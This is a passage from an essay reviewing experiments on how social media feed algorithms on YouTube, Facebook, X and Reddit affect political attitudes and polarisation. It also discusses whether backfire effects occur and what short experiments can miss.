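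The experiments could reliably detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04 on an attitude scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Nearly all the effects of slanted recommendations were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where attitudes moved right by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates whose first video was conservative.

Slanted recommendations also changed what people watched surprisingly little. The share of chosen videos from their own side rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, or about a quarter to half of a video per person over four choices. The videos themselves could be persuasive. Showing moderates a liberal first video instead of a conservative one had effects at least twice as large as the smallest effect of the recommendations that the experiments could detect. The experiments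 are therefore good evidence that one session with a slanted recommender does little, but weak evidence about the effect of watching one side's videos every evening.

In a fourth experiment, people could not choose their videos. They watched a series on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. This did not substantially change their attitudes either.

### Fewer like-minded sources on Facebook

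In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues report a three-month experiment on real feeds around the 2020 US presidential election. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, Facebook lowered the ranking of every post from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning.

| Source of posts | Usual feed | Changed feed |
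|---|---|---|
| Same political leaning | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposite political leaning | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed significantly, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them. For affective polarisation, the sample was large enough to detect a change of about 0.02.

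The experiment changed people's feeds much more than it changed their political news. The average participant saw 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143. For the median American user, only about 7% of posts were political. If the same was true of the posts that disappeared, participants lost three or four like-minded political posts a day. Nyhan and colleagues classified posts by source rather than content, so a "like-minded" post could be non-political, such as a relative's holiday photo.

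For ethical reasons, the researchers chose to reduce rather than increase like-minded content, and they acknowledge that increasing it might have a larger effect. People partly compensated by engaging more often with the like-minded posts they still saw. Meta staff took part in the research, but the academics controlled the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

### Less hostility on X

Some researchers suspected that a post's hostility matters more than which side it comes from. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) tested this on X during the 2024 election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as dislike of the other party, support for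 partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for a week. In one experiment it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91%. In the other it added hostile posts that matched the person's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own comparison group with an unchanged feed.

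| | Change in warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

The intervals only narrowly exclude zero, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, which is reassuring. In surveys inside the feed, participants also reported less anger and sadness when they saw fewer hostile posts, and more of both when they saw extra ones. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few guessed what answers the researchers expected.

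This experiment probably changed the mix of topics too. Before the changes, 32% of the posts people viewed were about politics or social issues, and a third of those were hostile. If ordinary posts of all kinds replaced the hostile ones, the political share would have fallen to about 25%. People may therefore have felt warmer partly because they saw less politics. An experiment could separate the effect of less hostility from the effect of less politics by replacing each hostile post with a calm one on the same subject.

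### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned people to X's personalised or chronological feed for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

People who switched from the chronological to the personalised feed became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of views on policy and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The views of people who switched the other way did not change significantly. Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

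The shift to the right seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If so, the switch increased issue polarisation, which a shift shared by everyone would not have done. The sample was too small to compare the groups reliably, so this is only a possibility.

The experiment can't show which feature of the algorithm mattered. Compared with the chronological feed, the personalised feed had more conservative posts, but it also had 58% fewer posts from news organisations, 27% more from political activists and 21% more from entertainment accounts.

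### Five algorithms on three platforms

The longest experiment is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). From September 2024 to February 2025, participants used Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer with a browser extension that showed them either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives. In the table below, "bridging" posts are those with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.

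| Change to the feed | Change in affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Bridging posts higher | Not significant |
| Bridging posts higher, hostile posts lower | −0.042 |
| Political posts that challenge party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Political posts that both parties' supporters would value | Not significant |
| Added news from 95 ideologically diverse sources | −0.044 |
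| All five together | −0.027 |

Across all five groups, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. They felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. For comparison, the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades.

The effect is small and not very certain. Stray and colleagues found significant changes in three of the ten main outcomes they tested, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. The estimates for all five algorithms pointed towards less polarisation, so chance is a less likely explanation. Empathy for the other party and support for partisan violence did not change significantly. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups shown added news or posts that challenged stereotypes.

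The system matched the added news to subjects the person already followed, so it offered a wider range of sources without aiming to introduce new topics. This suggests that a feed can reduce polarisation without a higher new-topic score. However, people's knowledge of the news did not improve.

Stray and colleagues' experiment also helps to explain why Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment found no effect on polarisation. Removing like-minded posts mostly made room for other posts that might have nothing to do with politics, whereas Stray and colleagues deliberately added news or promoted constructive posts. But the two experiments took place during different elections and measured polarisation differently, so the difference in results may have other causes.

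### Whether opposing views backfire

Showing people more opposing views could also make them more hostile. The best-known evidence is a 2018 experiment by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who paid American Twitter users to follow an automated account that shared messages from the other side. Republicans who followed it became more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change was not statistically significant.

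Ludwig and colleagues found a possible sign of the same reaction in Germany, where their estimates imply that the balanced feed raised affective polarisation by about 2.3 degrees among people with the most extreme politics. The published standard errors suggest that a rise of this size could easily be chance. The implied drop in tolerance among Swiss liberals might also be backfire, but it is estimated from even fewer people.

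The larger experiments give little evidence that backfire is common. On Facebook, raising the share of posts from opposing sources by about a third did not harden people's attitudes. In the YouTube experiments, the only significant differences were that people with balanced recommendations ended up less extreme than those with slanted ones, the opposite of what backfire would produce. On X, the personalised feed showed Democrats more conservative posts, and their views hardly changed.

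Some experiments have found that exposure to opposing news reduces polarisation. In a 2021 experiment cited by Stray and colleagues, the economist Ro'ee Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets with opposing views. The gap in their feelings towards the two parties shrank by about one degree.

A simulation can still make backfire, where people move away from opposing views, look powerful by assuming that it happens, as Lin and colleagues' model of creators does. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) also assumes backfire, but acknowledges that the evidence for it is contested. Some of the support it cites comes from teenagers' taste in clothes, while controlled experiments found little sign of backfire in people's opinions.

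Bail's result may still be right for the people and messages in that experiment. An account that repeats messages from the other party's politicians all day differs from a feed that adds a few articles from the other side. Hostility could be one reason the results differ, given Piccardi and colleagues' findings. Mattis and colleagues came closest to testing this by varying emotional language and alternative voices separately, but neither had more than a very small effect in one session. Platforms have good reason to check for backfire among people with strong views, but the evidence doesn't justify keeping opposing views away from everyone.

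### What short experiments can miss

Liu and colleagues' participants watched videos for 23 minutes on average, which is long for the field. When Liu and colleagues reviewed comparable experiments from ten years of the journal *PNAS*, the median exposure was 101 seconds. But many people have used YouTube for more than a decade, and none of these studies can show what years of slightly slanted recommendations do. Nyhan and colleagues note the same limitation in their three-month study of Facebook.

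A small effect matters much more if it grows over time. The 1.5 degrees in the six-month experiment would reach 15 degrees in five years if it grew at a steady rate, but would stay at 1.5 if it was the full effect of a different feed. Stray and colleagues think it is more likely to stay constant, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new algorithm in about three months. The one-week experiment on X found an effect of similar size, so comparing the two experiments also shows no sign of steady growth, although they changed feeds in different ways. On Facebook, long-time users responded no differently from newer ones.

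Another difficulty is that almost everyone has already used a personalised feed. In the experiment on X, people who got the personalised feed began following more conservative activists, and those accounts would remain in their feed if they later returned to the chronological one. After seven weeks of the personalised feed, people who had started with the chronological one had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feed. An experiment that only turns personalisation off could therefore find no effect even if personalisation had changed people's views years earlier.

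Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this could explain why a chronological feed had no political effect in an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, while leaving Facebook did have effects in other experiments. In a 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. But leaving also removes advertisements, arguments in the comments and everything else on the site, so it isn't a test of the recommender. The two groups on X may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, since only 24% of participants had chosen the chronological feed.

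The hardest effects for experiments to detect are those that reach everyone, including the control group. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that people learn from ranking which posts will spread, and that this gradually changes what is available for anyone to see. Suppose a platform's ranking encourages politicians to write angrier posts, and the hostile share of all political posts rises from 20% to 30%. An experiment then hides some hostile posts from one group, so that they make up 27% of the political posts that group sees and 30% of those the control group sees. Comparing the groups measures the effect of a 3-point difference in exposure, although the ranking caused a 10-point rise.

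Stray and colleagues expect that their algorithms would reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them, since creators would have a reason to write more constructive posts and users who became less polarised would share less polarising material. They also could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their browsing.

These are good reasons not to treat a null result from a short experiment as proof that recommenders are harmless. But they don't show that recommenders cause polarisation, because a slow or society-wide effect could increase or reduce it. For example, creators might respond to a bridging algorithm by writing thoughtful posts, or by writing insincere ones that score well. A claim of a large undetected effect still needs evidence of how the effect works, such as the changes in followed accounts on X, and evidence that it changes attitudes as well as feeds.

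The missing experiment on topics would need about 17,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, or fewer if researchers also surveyed everyone beforehand. It would have to run for at least several months and vary the range of topics while keeping the feed's political leaning, hostility and amount of politics the same. Otherwise, a feed with more gardening and astronomy might reduce users' hostility only because it contained less politics.
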